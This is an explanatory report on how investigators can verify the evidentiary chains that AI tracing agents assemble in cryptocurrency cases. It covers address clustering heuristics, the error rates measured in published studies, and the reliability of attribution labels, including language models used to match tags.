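# Verifying evidentiary chains that AI agents assemble for investigators and courts

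## From a ledger record to a named suspect

An evidentiary chain is an ordered series of steps, each based on a record or an inference, that leads from raw data to a conclusion about a person. Detectives and forensic accountants have long built such chains by hand from bank statements, phone records and seized papers. AI agents, which are language models that choose their own searches and tool calls over many steps and then report a result, now build them too. Investigators use these agents to search public ledgers, seized devices and commercial databases. A chain may end in the name of a person or a company, and one wrong link can make that name wrong.

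Cryptocurrency tracing is a good place to study the problem because much of the raw data is public and several companies sell the tools. Police have also occasionally seized a criminal service's internal records, so researchers can check a tool's results against them.

### What a public ledger records

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. New transactions are added in numbered blocks. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains, anyone can read every entry back to the first. Users hold, send and receive funds at addresses, which are strings of characters with no names attached. Anyone can create an address in a moment without showing identification, and a single user may have hundreds.

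To spend from an address, a user needs its private key, a secret number that software uses to sign the transaction. The computers on the network reject any transaction whose signature is invalid. An accepted entry therefore proves that a certain amount moved between certain addresses in a certain block, and that somebody with the right key authorised the move. The ledger does not record who that was. Business partners may share a key, a thief may have copied it, and an exchange (a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency) signs with its own keys on behalf of its customers.

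Vincent Danjean, who heads INTERPOL's laboratory for new technologies, counts this pseudonymity among the biggest difficulties in such cases. In the Basel Institute on Governance interview *Smarter blockchain investigations*, he says investigators usually get around it by following the money on the ledger from a suspect's wallet to a known service, such as an exchange, whose customer files may contain identifying information.

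### A ransom payment, followed to an account

In a hypothetical case, criminals lock a freight company's files and leave a note demanding 10 bitcoin at address A. The company pays. Two days later somebody spends the money at A together with money from several other addresses, and tracing software puts A into a cluster, a set of 80 addresses that the software infers one party controls. From one of them, 6 bitcoin go to a swap service, a business that takes in one currency and pays out another, often on a different blockchain. Nine minutes later the service pays out tokens of about the same value to address E on Ethereum. The tokens move from E to address D, which a commercial database lists as a deposit address of Exchange X. Police send X a legal demand for its records, and X replies that it assigned D to an account in the name of Daniel Marsh. Prosecutors charge Marsh with laundering the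 ransom.

Every claim in this story is a recorded fact, an inference, a label supplied by someone else or a legal conclusion.

| Step | Claim | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom payment | 10 bitcoin went from the company to A | Recorded fact | Ledger entry, the company's own records and the ransom note |
| Cluster | Whoever controls A controls 79 other addresses | Inference | A rule in the tracing software |
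| Swap, service | The 6 bitcoin went to a swap service | Supplied label | A vendor's database |
| Swap, match | The same money came out at E | Inference | Similar value, close timing |
| Deposit | D belongs to Exchange X | Supplied label, until X confirms it | A vendor's database |
| Account | X assigned D to an account in Marsh's name | Recorded fact | X's customer files |
| Control | Marsh himself moved the money | Inference | The account, plus whatever else police find |
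| Charge | Marsh knowingly laundered the ransom | Legal conclusion | A court's judgment on all of the above |

A recorded fact is an entry that a second person can look up. An inference is a conclusion that a person or program draws from records by applying a rule, and it can be false even if all the records are true. A supplied label, or attribution tag, is someone else's claim that an address or cluster is linked to a real service or person. A legal conclusion concerns a matter such as knowledge or guilt, which only a court can settle, however much ledger data there is.

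The swap shows how easily these can be confused. The ledgers record bitcoin going in on one blockchain and tokens coming out on another. In this case no entry on either ledger links the two, and the charge against Marsh depends on that link. Exchange X's reply has a similar gap, because it establishes whose name is on the account but not who moved the funds. TRM Labs, a San Francisco company that sells tracing software, tells investigators in its guide *Blockchain Evidence in Court* to expect to be asked whether someone else with access to the same wallet could have moved the funds.

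That guide divides blockchain evidence into on-chain data, analytical output and attribution, which correspond to the recorded facts, inferences and labels above. The company says that confusing them is a common reason cases fail in litigation. In June 2026, its larger competitor Chainalysis said that nobody had ever formally defined "cluster", the basic concept of the trade, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Proposes Standards for Tracing Blockchain Transactions*. Chainalysis said the word covers three distinct operations with different kinds of error, and it proposed separating structural claims, which rest on the transactions themselves, from attribution that rests on intelligence. So "inference" in the table may also cover several operations that go wrong in different ways.

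### What an agent does with the case

An investigator might ask an agent, in one request, to follow the ransom from address A and find anyone who may hold account records. The agent then makes a series of tool calls. It fetches the transactions at A, retrieves the cluster, follows the money out of it, looks up each new address in the label database, searches Ethereum for a payout that fits the swap, and stops at D because an exchange keeps customer files. Then it draws the path as a graph and writes a report.

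Commercial products already cover most of this list. TRM Labs' *Investigative Assistant*, the product page for its Co-Case Agent, describes software that traces funds forward and backward over several transfers, identifies the exchanges where money left the ledger, and explains who probably controls each address on the graph. In August 2026 the company added an editable report, which its *Product & Blockchain Intelligence Releases · August 2026* (2026) calls "court-ready".

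The finished chain does not show every choice the agent made. Ten bitcoin reached A, but the chain accounts for only six. Another investigator might have traced the remaining four, or looked at the other customers the swap service paid in those nine minutes. Every sentence in a report on Marsh can be accurate even if the report omits a payout that would have cleared him.

Before agents, different people were responsible for different links in the chain. TRM Labs points out that the investigator who traces the funds rarely builds the database of labels and did not write the clustering logic behind the graph on the screen. An agent draws on the same database and logic, so the evidence still comes from separate sources, but it is handled differently. A human tracer who copied a label from a database had a chance to notice that she was borrowing it. An agent can take in the cluster, the swap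 match and the label in one run and report them in the same tone as the ledger entries. TRM Labs' *Documenting AI-assisted Blockchain Investigations* acknowledges that speed can create "the appearance of a documented analysis without the substance of one". The company says the investigator's main task moves from tracing the money to validating what the platform has already found.

The same system can also end up doing the checking. Co-Case Agent reviews graphs for tracing mistakes and may well catch an error in how a graph was drawn. But it uses the same company's labels, so a false label for address D would pass through both the trace and the review. Danjean favours automation because manual tracing cannot keep up with the volume of crime, but he insists in the Basel Institute on Governance interview that investigators remain able to verify results by hand. He also wants the methods to stand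 up to independent validation.

### The agents on sale in 2026

TRM Labs released Co-Case Agent on 25 March 2026, at no extra cost to all customers of its main investigation software, who include police forces, regulators and banks. Chainalysis presented its own agents on 31 March. They draw on billions of screened transactions and more than ten million earlier investigations, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Launches Blockchain Intelligence Agents* (2026). By June the company was offering a government-only webinar for police, regulators and tax officials, with demonstrations of plain-language queries and automated workflows, according to Infosec Conferences' *Chainalysis AI agents in Data Solutions* (2026). The National AI Centre's *Chainalysis*, an entry in an Australian government directory, adds fund tracing across blockchains and report writing to these functions. PYMNTS's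 *Chainalysis Launches AI Agents for Crypto Crime Investigations* reports that a third supplier, Elliptic, is introducing a similar system.

The products are also expanding beyond ledger data. TRM Labs' chief executive, Esteban Castano, told Roberts (2026), in *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion*, that the company's mission is now to map online crime in general. In October it launched Ardence, an investigation platform for cases of fraud, cybercrime, child exploitation and terrorist financing. Ardence combines intelligence from more than 60 partners, each of which is another source of labels that the investigator did not make.

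Both companies say that the human user stays in charge, though each is describing its own product. TRM Labs (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that "investigators remain in control at every step", that the agent does not silently rewrite graphs, and that a log captures every interaction. In PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Puts AI on the Crypto Crime Beat*, Emmanuel Marot, a vice president at Chainalysis, called his company's agents "end-to-end mini investigations" and said, "Our users remain in control all the time." The Paypers reported that Chainalysis also promises that the same inputs will always give the same outputs in high-stakes work. That helps a reviewer repeat a search, but a wrong label will still produce the same wrong answer each time.

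The value of the promise of control depends on what the user can see and has time to check. Neither TRM's launch announcement nor its product page gives an error rate for the agent. Chainalysis intends its agents for compliance analysts and executives as well as trained investigators, and the analysts and executives are less likely to recognise a weak link. TRM Labs' August release goes further in one respect, since agents that customers connect to its monitoring service can dismiss or escalate alerts. A person may approve each of those decisions individually, or may have approved them all in advance with one instruction.

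### Counting the errors

An error rate means little without ground truth, independent data that show which answer is right. For the cluster in the ransom case, ground truth might be the criminals' own wallet files on a seized laptop. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg compared Chainalysis's attributions with ground truth from three services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. An investigator in a live case usually has no such data when she must decide whether to ask for a freeze.

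Suppose that police do find the laptop, and that the software had considered 10,000 addresses in all when it built its cluster of 80.

| | Really the criminals' | Really someone else's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Left out | 10 | 9,910 | 9,920 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,950 items that do not belong, the method wrongly includes 40. These are false positives, and the false-positive rate is 40 out of 9,950, or 0.4 percent. Precision is the share of included items that belong, which is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of the items that belong that the method finds, which is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent.

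All three figures describe the same cluster, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.4 percent false-positive rate. For a person whose address is in the cluster, precision matters most, and here it is no better than a coin toss. The false-positive rate looks small because its denominator includes thousands of addresses that nobody would have suspected. Accuracy, the share of all 10,000 addresses that the software sorted correctly, is 99.5 percent, which hides the low precision. Thomson Reuters says that leading companies in this business hold themselves to an accuracy of 99 percent or more, a standard the cluster in the table would meet.

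### Whom a wrong link harms

The harm can come long before a trial. TRM Labs tells investigators that a vendor's label would not survive competent cross-examination on its own, but is often enough to open an investigation or support a warrant application. Freezes can come even sooner because stolen funds move quickly. In November 2026, TRM launched a service that helps police trace stolen cryptocurrency, prepare evidence and send urgent freeze requests to platforms (Jones, 2026, *TRM Labs Builds Rapid Response Layer for Stolen Crypto*).

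Exchange customers are the most exposed to mistaken suspicion, because investigators usually connect a trace to a name through an exchange. A thief may have stolen Marsh's password and used his account, or a relative who shares his computer may have used it without his knowledge. In either case, he could lose access to his savings and would have to explain transfers he never saw.

A different mistake can implicate people who used the same service as a criminal. The swap service in the ransom case had other customers, and one of them may have received a similar sum within the same nine minutes. Software can also wrongly add such people's addresses to the cluster itself. TRM Labs calls this over-clustering and warns that it is not obvious without scrutiny. A faulty rule can affect many people at once. For scale, one rule that the company introduced in August 2026 labelled roughly 103,000 deposit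 addresses of a single payment service.

Even when every link is correct, a chain can lead to someone who received the money later and did nothing wrong. If the criminals had spent some of the tokens at E on a used van, the seller's address would be one transfer away from a ransom, and his own exchange might give him a high risk score. TRM Labs therefore advises analysts to record whether the contact was direct or ran through several transfers, which way the money flowed, and when.

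## Grouping addresses into wallets, and how often it goes wrong

In the ransom case, the trace ran from address A to another of the 80 addresses in its cluster. Tracing software builds these clusters using rules about how people usually spend bitcoin, and those rules sometimes group addresses that belong to different people.

### Addresses that pay together

A bitcoin payment works much like a cash payment. Each sum an address receives stays there as a separate piece. A transaction uses up whole pieces, called inputs, and creates new ones, called outputs. Suppose a wallet, the software that keeps a user's keys, holds a piece of 3 bitcoin at one address and a piece of 4 at another. To pay somebody 6, it has to spend both pieces, and the network accepts the transaction only if it carries a valid signature for each address.

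The co-spend heuristic, which researchers also call the multi-input heuristic, is the rule that all addresses funding one Bitcoin transaction belong to the same party. The reasoning is that people keep their private keys to themselves, so whoever signed for several addresses must hold all their keys. *Heuristic*, a page on a Tampa defence lawyer's site that reproduces a US court's account of the rule, quotes the paper that introduced Bitcoin as saying that transactions with several inputs "necessarily reveal that their inputs were owned by the same owner". "Necessarily" is too strong, because a valid transaction proves only that somebody signed for each address, and a different person could have signed for each one.

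Tracing software applies the rule to the whole ledger. The most popular tools do this before anyone knows whose addresses they are grouping, according to *Blockchain Analytics is Tricky at Scale*, an article by investigators at the exchange Coinbase that Digital Money Box reposted. The software merges any two groups that share an address.

In a simple example, Anna controls addresses 1, 2 and 3, and Ben, whom she has never met, controls 4 and 5.

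| Transaction | Addresses that fund it | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} |
| Anna pays her rent | 1 and 2 | {1, 2} {3} {4} {5} |
| Anna buys a laptop | 2 and 3 | {1, 2, 3} {4} {5} |
| Ben pays a supplier | 4 and 5 | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5} |
| Anna and Ben join in one transaction | 3 and 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

Addresses 1 and 3 never paid for anything together, but the software correctly groups them because Anna used address 2 twice. In the last transaction, Anna and Ben each signed for their own address, but the software wrongly concludes that all five addresses belong to one party.

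Five addresses make ten pairs. Three pairs among Anna's addresses and one between Ben's share an owner. The other six are false, and they all come from the single link between addresses 3 and 4. In general, one wrong link between a wallet of *m* addresses and a wallet of *n* creates *m* × *n* false pairs. For two wallets of 40 addresses, that is 1,600. Half the addresses in the resulting cluster of 80 would belong to somebody else, which is what the seized laptop revealed in the ransom case.

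Despite this weakness, the rule works well much of the time. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, attribute this largely to careless users, who reuse old addresses and combine funds unnecessarily. Big services do the same on a large scale. In the ledger at the time, 1,955 clusters, each with between 1,000 and 10 million addresses, held 16 percent of all addresses. Fretter worked for the tracing company Elliptic.

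### Guessing which output is change

The payment of 6 bitcoin leaves almost 1 bitcoin over. The wallet returns this change to its owner, usually at a new address. The co-spend heuristic cannot connect the new address to the old ones until the owner spends from both the new address and an old one in the same transaction, which may never happen. So tracing software also tries to recognise change directly. The ledger shows two outputs, of 6 and 0.9998 bitcoin, but does not mark which one is the change.

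Several clues help distinguish the payment from the change. People tend to pay round sums, which suggests that 6 was the payment. The inputs also suggest this, because the piece of 3 alone would have covered a payment of 0.9998. Change often goes to an address of the same technical format as the sender's. If whoever later spends one of the outputs uses the same software settings as the original sender, the two are probably the same person. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes another common method, the one-time-change heuristic, which looks for an output address that its owner uses only once.

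A wrong guess assigns the recipient's address to the payer's wallet. Suppose the ransomware group had bought its van with bitcoin. The seller should appear one transfer away from the criminals. If the software mistook the payment for change, it would instead put his address in their cluster, along with every address it had already grouped with his.

### Learning the habits of a service

Behavioural clustering starts from the way a particular service handles money. An analyst might deposit a small sum at an exchange and watch where it goes. If the exchange empties its customers' deposit addresses into one collecting address every night and always pays the same fee, the analyst can turn that pattern into a rule, and software then searches the ledger for every other address that fits.

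Some grouping rules rely on habits common to a whole trade. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) describes a rule for mining pools, groups that share the rewards for adding blocks to the ledger. The rule puts all the outputs of a reward transaction into one group, because pools tend to gather their earnings together. The paper calls such rules, like the change heuristic, fundamentally probabilistic and prone to error. One danger is that two unrelated businesses may have the same habits because they run the same software, so a rule could wrongly group their addresses together.

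Chainalysis says it uses hundreds of rules written for individual services, on both Bitcoin-style and Ethereum-style ledgers. Behaviour matters more on Ethereum because an ordinary transaction there has only one sending address, so the co-spend heuristic can't link it to others.

Anyone with a copy of the ledger can repeat a co-spend grouping. Behavioural rules are harder to check because vendors keep the details private. Roman Sterlingov was prosecuted over Bitcoin Fog, a mixer (a service that pools customers' funds to hide who paid whom). According to Reason, the defence received a more detailed account of Chainalysis's behavioural rules only at the court's urging. That account did not exist when the government's two experts wrote their reports.

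### When strangers share a transaction or a key

Anna and Ben's joint transaction was a small CoinJoin, a transaction in which several parties combine their payments. In a more typical one, ten people might each put in 1 bitcoin and each receive 1 bitcoin at a new address. Each participant checks the whole transaction and signs only for her own input, so nobody has to share a key. An observer cannot tell which output belongs to whom, and the co-spend heuristic treats the ten strangers as one party. Both criminals and law-abiding people who want financial privacy use CoinJoins.

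Software can often spot a CoinJoin by its many equal outputs and exclude it from the grouping. A PayJoin is harder to recognise because it looks like an ordinary purchase, even though the buyer and seller both contribute inputs. Its designers meant it to defeat the co-spend heuristic.

Custody causes a different problem, because the software may be right about who holds the keys and still mislead the reader. An exchange often spends from many of its customers' deposit addresses at once. The Coinbase investigators' article traces one address to a cluster of more than 990,000, all controlled by the trading platform LocalBitcoins. The cluster correctly shows that LocalBitcoins could move the money, but not whose money it was. An investigator who assumes that all the addresses in a cluster belong to one person will mistake one customer for another.

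The heuristic fails when two parties share a key. The Mt. Gox exchange once let customers import private keys from their own wallets, after which both the customer and the exchange could sign for the same address. When the exchange spent from that address along with its own, the software merged the customer's earlier wallet with the exchange and with the wallets of other customers who had done the same. Harrigan and Fretter found that this cluster had grown to more than 10 million addresses.

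*Quality over Quantity* offers a more cautious method, KeyLinker, which joins addresses only if they share a public key, the published counterpart of a private key. The paper says this produces no false merges because the match between keys is cryptographically proven. That is true of the keys, but the Mt. Gox customers show that two parties can hold the same key.

A sudden jump in a cluster's size may indicate a bad merge and is a reason to recheck the cluster. Harrigan and Fretter found that clusters normally grow by taking in one or two small groups at a time, and that two large clusters rarely merge. They looked at the 0.01 percent of transactions that caused the biggest jumps in cluster size while Mt. Gox was in business, and most of those transactions spent money from the Mt. Gox cluster.

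One group of researchers knew of no published rule in 2016 for splitting a cluster once software had merged it. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a model on the overall pattern of transactions, then arranges a cluster's addresses in a tree of smaller groups. If two branches have little in common, the merge that joined them is suspect.

### What the early tests could measure

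For a 2015 master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Jonas Nick tested four clustering rules on 37,585 real wallets whose addresses he already knew. He had collected the addresses through a flaw in lightweight wallets, which do not keep a full copy of the ledger. These wallets exposed their addresses when they asked other computers for their transactions. Harrigan and Fretter report that the co-spend heuristic found more than 69 percent of the addresses.

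That figure measures recall, not how many of other people's addresses the rule might wrongly add. It also covers users of one kind of wallet software, who do not behave like an exchange or a drug market.

Möser and Narayanan (2021) tested change guesses on a far larger scale in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, using the ledger itself to find the correct answers. When an owner later spends change together with coins from an address he had used before, the co-spend heuristic reveals which output of the earlier transaction was the change. They collected 53 million such transactions and kept 35.26 million after removing doubtful ones.

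The weakness of this method is that its ground truth comes from another heuristic, so an unrecognised CoinJoin would introduce errors into it. Möser and Narayanan removed the CoinJoins they could recognise and acknowledged that they could not fully verify the rest. Careful users, who avoid reusing addresses, are also less likely to appear in the data.

Most of the 26 tested variants of the change heuristic made few mistakes, but each found only about 10 to 30 percent of the change outputs. A majority vote among the variants, with a high threshold for agreement, found about 39 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.06 percent. A random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, found 82 percent at the same rate. On 11,196 transactions connected with the Locky and Cerber ransomware, it scored a randomly chosen change output higher than a randomly chosen payment output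 99.6 percent of the time.

They then applied the program to about 300 million transactions to enlarge real clusters, using a strict threshold equivalent to a false-positive rate of 0.044 percent. It identified 155.56 million change outputs. If the error rate was the same as in the test, about 130,000 of those links were false, or fewer than one in a thousand.

Many clusters still merged into one, which contained 223.9 million addresses. Of 273 clusters labeled as known services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, 113 ended up inside it. Anyone who relied on that grouping would have concluded that 113 separate services were one party.

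Möser and Narayanan prevented most of this by also using the program's confident predictions that an output was not change. If an output almost certainly went to someone else, the software could not later merge the payer with the recipient, whatever other links suggested. With this safeguard, how often labelled services merged depended on how many false change guesses the researchers would accept.

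| False-positive rate of a single change guess | Cases of labelled services merging |
|---|---|
| 0.044 percent | 7 |
| 0.1 percent | 12 |
| 1 percent | 60 |

Here, an error rate of 1 percent per guess produced 60 false mergers among 273 services, even with the safeguard on. A vendor's error rate for individual links therefore doesn't show how accurate the finished clusters are.

Leaving out change guesses altogether also has a drawback. When Möser and Narayanan added them, the amount of bitcoin they could trace from 15 darknet markets to exchanges rose by 13.8 percent. It makes sense for vendors to use change guesses, and for customers to ask how strict the threshold is.

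### Chainalysis against three seized services

*Ghost Clusters*, which Lubbertsen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, examined a commercial product, unlike either of these tests. The researchers first interviewed front-line police officers about how they trace cryptocurrency, so that the test would measure what matters in an investigation. They then compared the seized records with Chainalysis's data on the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, looking at the lists of addresses, the flows of money and the roles that different addresses played.

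Depending on the service, Chainalysis identified between 24.54 and 94.85 percent of its addresses, with false positives below 0.5 percent. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) gives rounded results for each service.

| Service | Addresses that Chainalysis had found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Hansa Market | 79 percent | 0.15 percent |
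| Wall Street Market | 95 percent | 0.11 percent |

Lubbertsen and colleagues describe Chainalysis's attribution as a reliable lower bound. When the tool assigned an address to one of these services, it was almost always right. But it missed three out of four BestMixer addresses, so a missing attribution meant little, at least for that service. Coverage also changed over time and depended heavily on whether Chainalysis had identified certain key addresses.

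Missing addresses can harm innocent people too. An address that the tool does not recognise as BestMixer's looks like somebody's private wallet. An investigator or an agent may then follow the money through the mixer to another customer, who had nothing to do with the crime.

The false-positive figure cannot be interpreted without its denominator, which the study's abstract omits. Marrinan assumes the denominator is the set of addresses Chainalysis had assigned to the service, and converts the worst result into "99.85% accuracy for what was in their tool". If that is right, a cluster of 100,000 addresses would contain about 150 that belong to other people. If the figure is instead a false-positive rate in the strict sense, it is much less reassuring, because the ransom cluster, half of which belonged to strangers, would also have a rate below 0.5 percent.

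Marrinan's interpretation seems more likely. A seized server contains a list of the service's own addresses, which researchers can compare directly with the vendor's list, but they would have to decide for themselves which outsiders to count. An expert who quotes the figure in a report should still know which interpretation is correct, because errors are rare under one, while under the other the figure provides very little information about the person whose address is in the cluster.

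Chainalysis advertises a "~0.01% false positive rate and 95% illicit address coverage", but according to Marrinan's figures, no service in the study had both. The 0.01 percent comes from BestMixer, where coverage was 25 percent, and the 95 percent comes from Wall Street Market, where the false-positive figure was eleven times higher. All these error figures are low, but an investigator who copied the company's claim into a sworn statement would be presenting results from two different services as a single result.

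The results also can't be applied to other vendors. Lubbertsen and colleagues included a second provider in part of their work, and the comparison showed how hard it is to generalise. The evidence is limited even for Chainalysis. Marrinan, who thinks well of the industry, calls the three services a tiny sample of the company's data.

### The objection that the toolmakers knew the answers

In February 2026 the news site Blockhead published a critique of these results, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted as *Hazy Transparency* (2026). The critique is not neutral, since it was written by people who had contributed to a court filing that attacked the reliability of Chainalysis's tools. It mainly objects to the choice of the three services, which police had seized long before the study and the tracing industry knew well. Because so few seized services exist, vendors presumably develop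 their tools on the same ones that researchers later use to test those tools.

Statisticians call this in-sample testing. It is like an exam whose questions the students have already seen. A real investigation is out-of-sample, because the tool is used on a service whose records nobody has seen.

The low coverage of BestMixer counts somewhat against this objection, because Chainalysis would have found far more than a quarter of the addresses if it had simply copied the seized records into its database. Knowledge of a service could still have helped in less obvious ways, for example by showing engineers which wrongly included addresses to delete. The best test would use a copy of the vendor's cluster from the day before the police raid, because no one could have corrected it with hindsight.

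The critics also ran their own test, using Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. Its customers pay into a common pool and later withdraw to other addresses, so each withdrawal draws on everyone's earlier deposits. The co-spend heuristic does not apply to Ethereum, so the critics converted the data into Bitcoin-style transactions. Ten deposits followed by ten withdrawals became a single CoinJoin with ten inputs and ten outputs, with extra bookkeeping for money that stayed in the pool. They then applied the heuristic and counted its mistakes, which they could identify because they had written the conversion themselves.

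In each of the ten Tornado Cash pools, the heuristic's false-positive rate, the share of outsiders it wrongly included, was at least 7 percent, and its false-negative rate, the share of true members it missed, was at least 18 percent. In four pools both rates were above 50 percent. That is worse than guessing, because the two rates for random selection add up to 100 percent whatever share of addresses is included. For example, a program that included three in every ten addresses at random would wrongly include 30 percent of outsiders and miss 70 percent of members.

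The conversion arguably guarantees failure, because the co-spend heuristic is meant for transactions funded by one party and the critics tested it only on transactions funded by many. They acknowledge this, calling the test "particularly brutal" and saying that the heuristic's assumptions do not hold at all for Tornado Cash. Competent analysts also try to remove CoinJoins before they group addresses, as Möser and Narayanan did. The 7 percent is therefore not an error rate for Chainalysis or for any real Bitcoin service.

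One part of the argument still holds despite the reply. MEXC's article points out that the heuristic evidently works for some kinds of service and fails for others, and that an investigator who comes across a new service may be unable to tell which kind it is. The critics could read Tornado Cash's program code, but the operators of a hidden market do not publish theirs.

### Records from exchanges that nobody had seized

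A better test would use real Bitcoin addresses from services that were not already well-known examples. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*. European law obliges cryptocurrency companies to report certain data. The researchers obtained lists of addresses that these companies had reported as their own, then measured the co-spend heuristic in nine ways.

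Among the addresses that companies had reported, the heuristic never merged one company with another, and it put 71 percent of the pairs that belonged to the same company into the same cluster. But most of that success came from one large company, and the calculation left out every address that no company had reported.

Those other addresses greatly affect how many errors a researcher finds. Suppose a cluster has 36 addresses that belong to an exchange and 64 that are not on anybody's list. A researcher who deletes the 64 before checking will find no errors. When Müller and colleagues evaluated complete clusters, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. The heuristic often recovered only part of a company's wallet, or put the company's addresses in a much larger cluster. For some companies it failed almost completely.

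The precision figure may be too low. If a company's list was incomplete, some of the addresses counted as errors did belong to the company. The test also covered only the plain heuristic, without the filters and extra rules that commercial vendors add. It would therefore be wrong to tell a court that 64 percent of the addresses in a Chainalysis cluster belong to someone else.

The test by Müller and colleagues is directly relevant to free tools, however. The Coinbase investigators' article names two public websites, CryptoID and WalletExplorer, that apply the co-spend heuristic automatically and show the result as a finished cluster. An agent that looks up an address on such a site may get something close to what Müller and colleagues tested, and an investigator who reads the agent's report may assume the cluster came from a commercial database.

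The difference between this result and the one in *Ghost Clusters* is hard to explain precisely because the studies differ in tool, type of service and source of records. Careful filtering by Chainalysis probably accounts for some of it. Researchers would have to run the commercial product against the European lists to find out how much.

### What an investigator may quote

No measured error rate exists for a service that nobody has seized, so an investigator should not quote one. The figure of less than 0.5 percent applies to Chainalysis's data on three particular services, the 0.36 to the plain co-spend heuristic on a group of European companies, and the 7 percent to artificial data. None of these figures can be assumed to hold for the ransomware group's 80 addresses.

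She can still report what researchers have found, as long as she says what they tested. For example, she could write: "In a 2025 study of three seized services, this vendor's attributions contained fewer than 0.5 percent false positives; the error rate for the present cluster is unknown." If she used a free website, she would have to leave out the vendor's result and cite the European test instead. Müller and colleagues tell prosecutors and judges to consider how much the heuristic's reliability varies between services whenever they use a cluster to justify suspicion, seize funds or prove guilt. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) also warn that these techniques always carry a risk of false positives, which matters more in police work than in academic research.

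Chainalysis says it can also check its clusters against exchanges' real records, because exchanges among its customers share thousands of addresses with it a day. This helps mainly with legitimate businesses, since ransomware groups don't share their addresses with the company.

The investigator can examine the cluster itself. The case against Marsh requires a sound connection between address A, which received the ransom, and the address that paid the swap service, but it does not require all 80 addresses to belong together. She can ask the vendor, or instruct her agent, to list every transaction that connects those two addresses and to name the rule behind each link. If the connection depends on one transaction, she should check whether it could be a CoinJoin or a PayJoin, or whether the link relies only on a guess about which output was change. The connection is much stronger if several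 separate transactions support it and do not all depend on the same doubtful guess. If the vendor will not disclose the links, she cannot check its conclusion, and she should say so before anyone asks an exchange to freeze an account.

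## Naming the owner and following mixed money

Even a perfect cluster is only a list of addresses. To accuse someone, an investigator also needs a label identifying their owner. If the stolen money has mixed with other money, she needs a rule for deciding which money to follow.

### Where labels come from

An attribution tag usually holds a name and a category, such as "Exchange X" and "exchange". Investigators create some tags through test purchases, in which they order something from a hidden market and note the payment address. Police copy others from the records of a seized server. Programs scrape addresses that people have posted online, and customers of the tracing companies report addresses they know, including their own.

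A test purchase establishes the owner of one address on one day. A seized list covers many more addresses, but only up to the date of the raid. A scraped tag is only as reliable as the person who posted it, and anyone can post a rival's address on a forum and call it a scam. Customer reports depend on whether the customer understood what she saw.

Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) find that tags vary widely in reliability. If an investigator finds a donation address on the Internet Archive's own website and labels it "Internet Archive" after careful thought, the tag is highly reliable. A tag is at the other extreme if an unknown party collected it at an unknown time by an unknown method, and a tool then spread it over many addresses by clustering. Clustering can apply one tag to hundreds of thousands of addresses, and if it wrongly merges two people's wallets, both people get the same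 name.

A short label can also be ambiguous. Fröwis and colleagues point out that an address tagged "ransomware" might belong to the attacker, a victim or someone else connected with ransomware. In the ransom case, the freight company's address could carry the same tag as address A.

### Copied, outdated and conflicting tags

Databases often copy tags from one another, so matching tags in two databases may come from a single claim. A copy may lack the original's date and source, and it does not change when somebody corrects the original. Fröwis and colleagues say anyone who has shared a false tag must inform the recipients, and should mark the address so that software does not repeat the mistake. An agent working from a saved copy of a database would miss later corrections.

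A tag can also start out correct and become wrong later. An exchange might sell its business, or give a former customer's deposit address to a new customer. Software regroups clusters as the ledger grows, so a cluster's tag may come to cover addresses that were not in the cluster when an analyst tagged it. The investigator therefore needs to know who controlled the address on the day of the payment.

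Some conflicts between tags are only differences in wording. One database may call an exchange "btc-e" and another "btc-e.com", and a tracing tool may treat these as two companies. Real conflicts can be useful warnings. Fröwis and colleagues describe a clustering method that does not merge two groups if their tags conflict, since one cluster is unlikely to be both an exchange and a darknet market.

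### Matching labels with language models

In *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities*, Avice, Haslhofer and colleagues (2025) used language models to resolve the differences in wording. They used a list of 2,862 known services and organisations kept by GraphSense, an open-source tracing platform with more than 500,000 public tags. For each tag, a text search compared three-character fragments and picked the five most likely names from the list. The model then chose one of the five or answered that none matched. For example, given the label "curvefinance_UST-StableSwapUST", it had to choose Curve Finance over TrustSwap and three other candidates.

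In a preliminary test, the right name was among the five candidates 93 percent of the time. Avice and colleagues then ran the whole process on three datasets totaling about 2,000 samples. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 percent only if both are perfect.

| Data | GPT-4o, run remotely | Mistral 7B-Instruct, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSense tags | 85 percent | 82 percent |
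| Tags gathered from several databases | 80 percent | 69 percent |
| Reports of cryptocurrency crimes | 79 percent | 55 percent |

GPT-4o made roughly 150 mistakes, but it named the wrong entity in less than 1 percent of cases. Most of its mistakes were failures to find a match that existed, which Avice and colleagues consider the less harmful error. The local models named the wrong entity more often than they missed the right one. This matters for police forces, which may prefer local models because they keep case data on the force's own computers.

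Some complete failures don't show in the averages. Every model was wrong on all 20 tags for the trading service 0x. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored above 90 percent with some wordings of the instructions and close to zero with others. Giving it five examples removed most of this variation.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably match names better. But the experiment tested only whether a model could interpret a label correctly, not whether the label was true. If a vendor had wrongly assigned address D to Exchange X, even a model that interpreted every label correctly would still link D to X.

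The investigator would probably discover that mistake when she asked X for its records, because X would reply that it had never used the address. She cannot check a label this way if it names a hidden market that closed years ago.

### Four ways to divide a mixed balance

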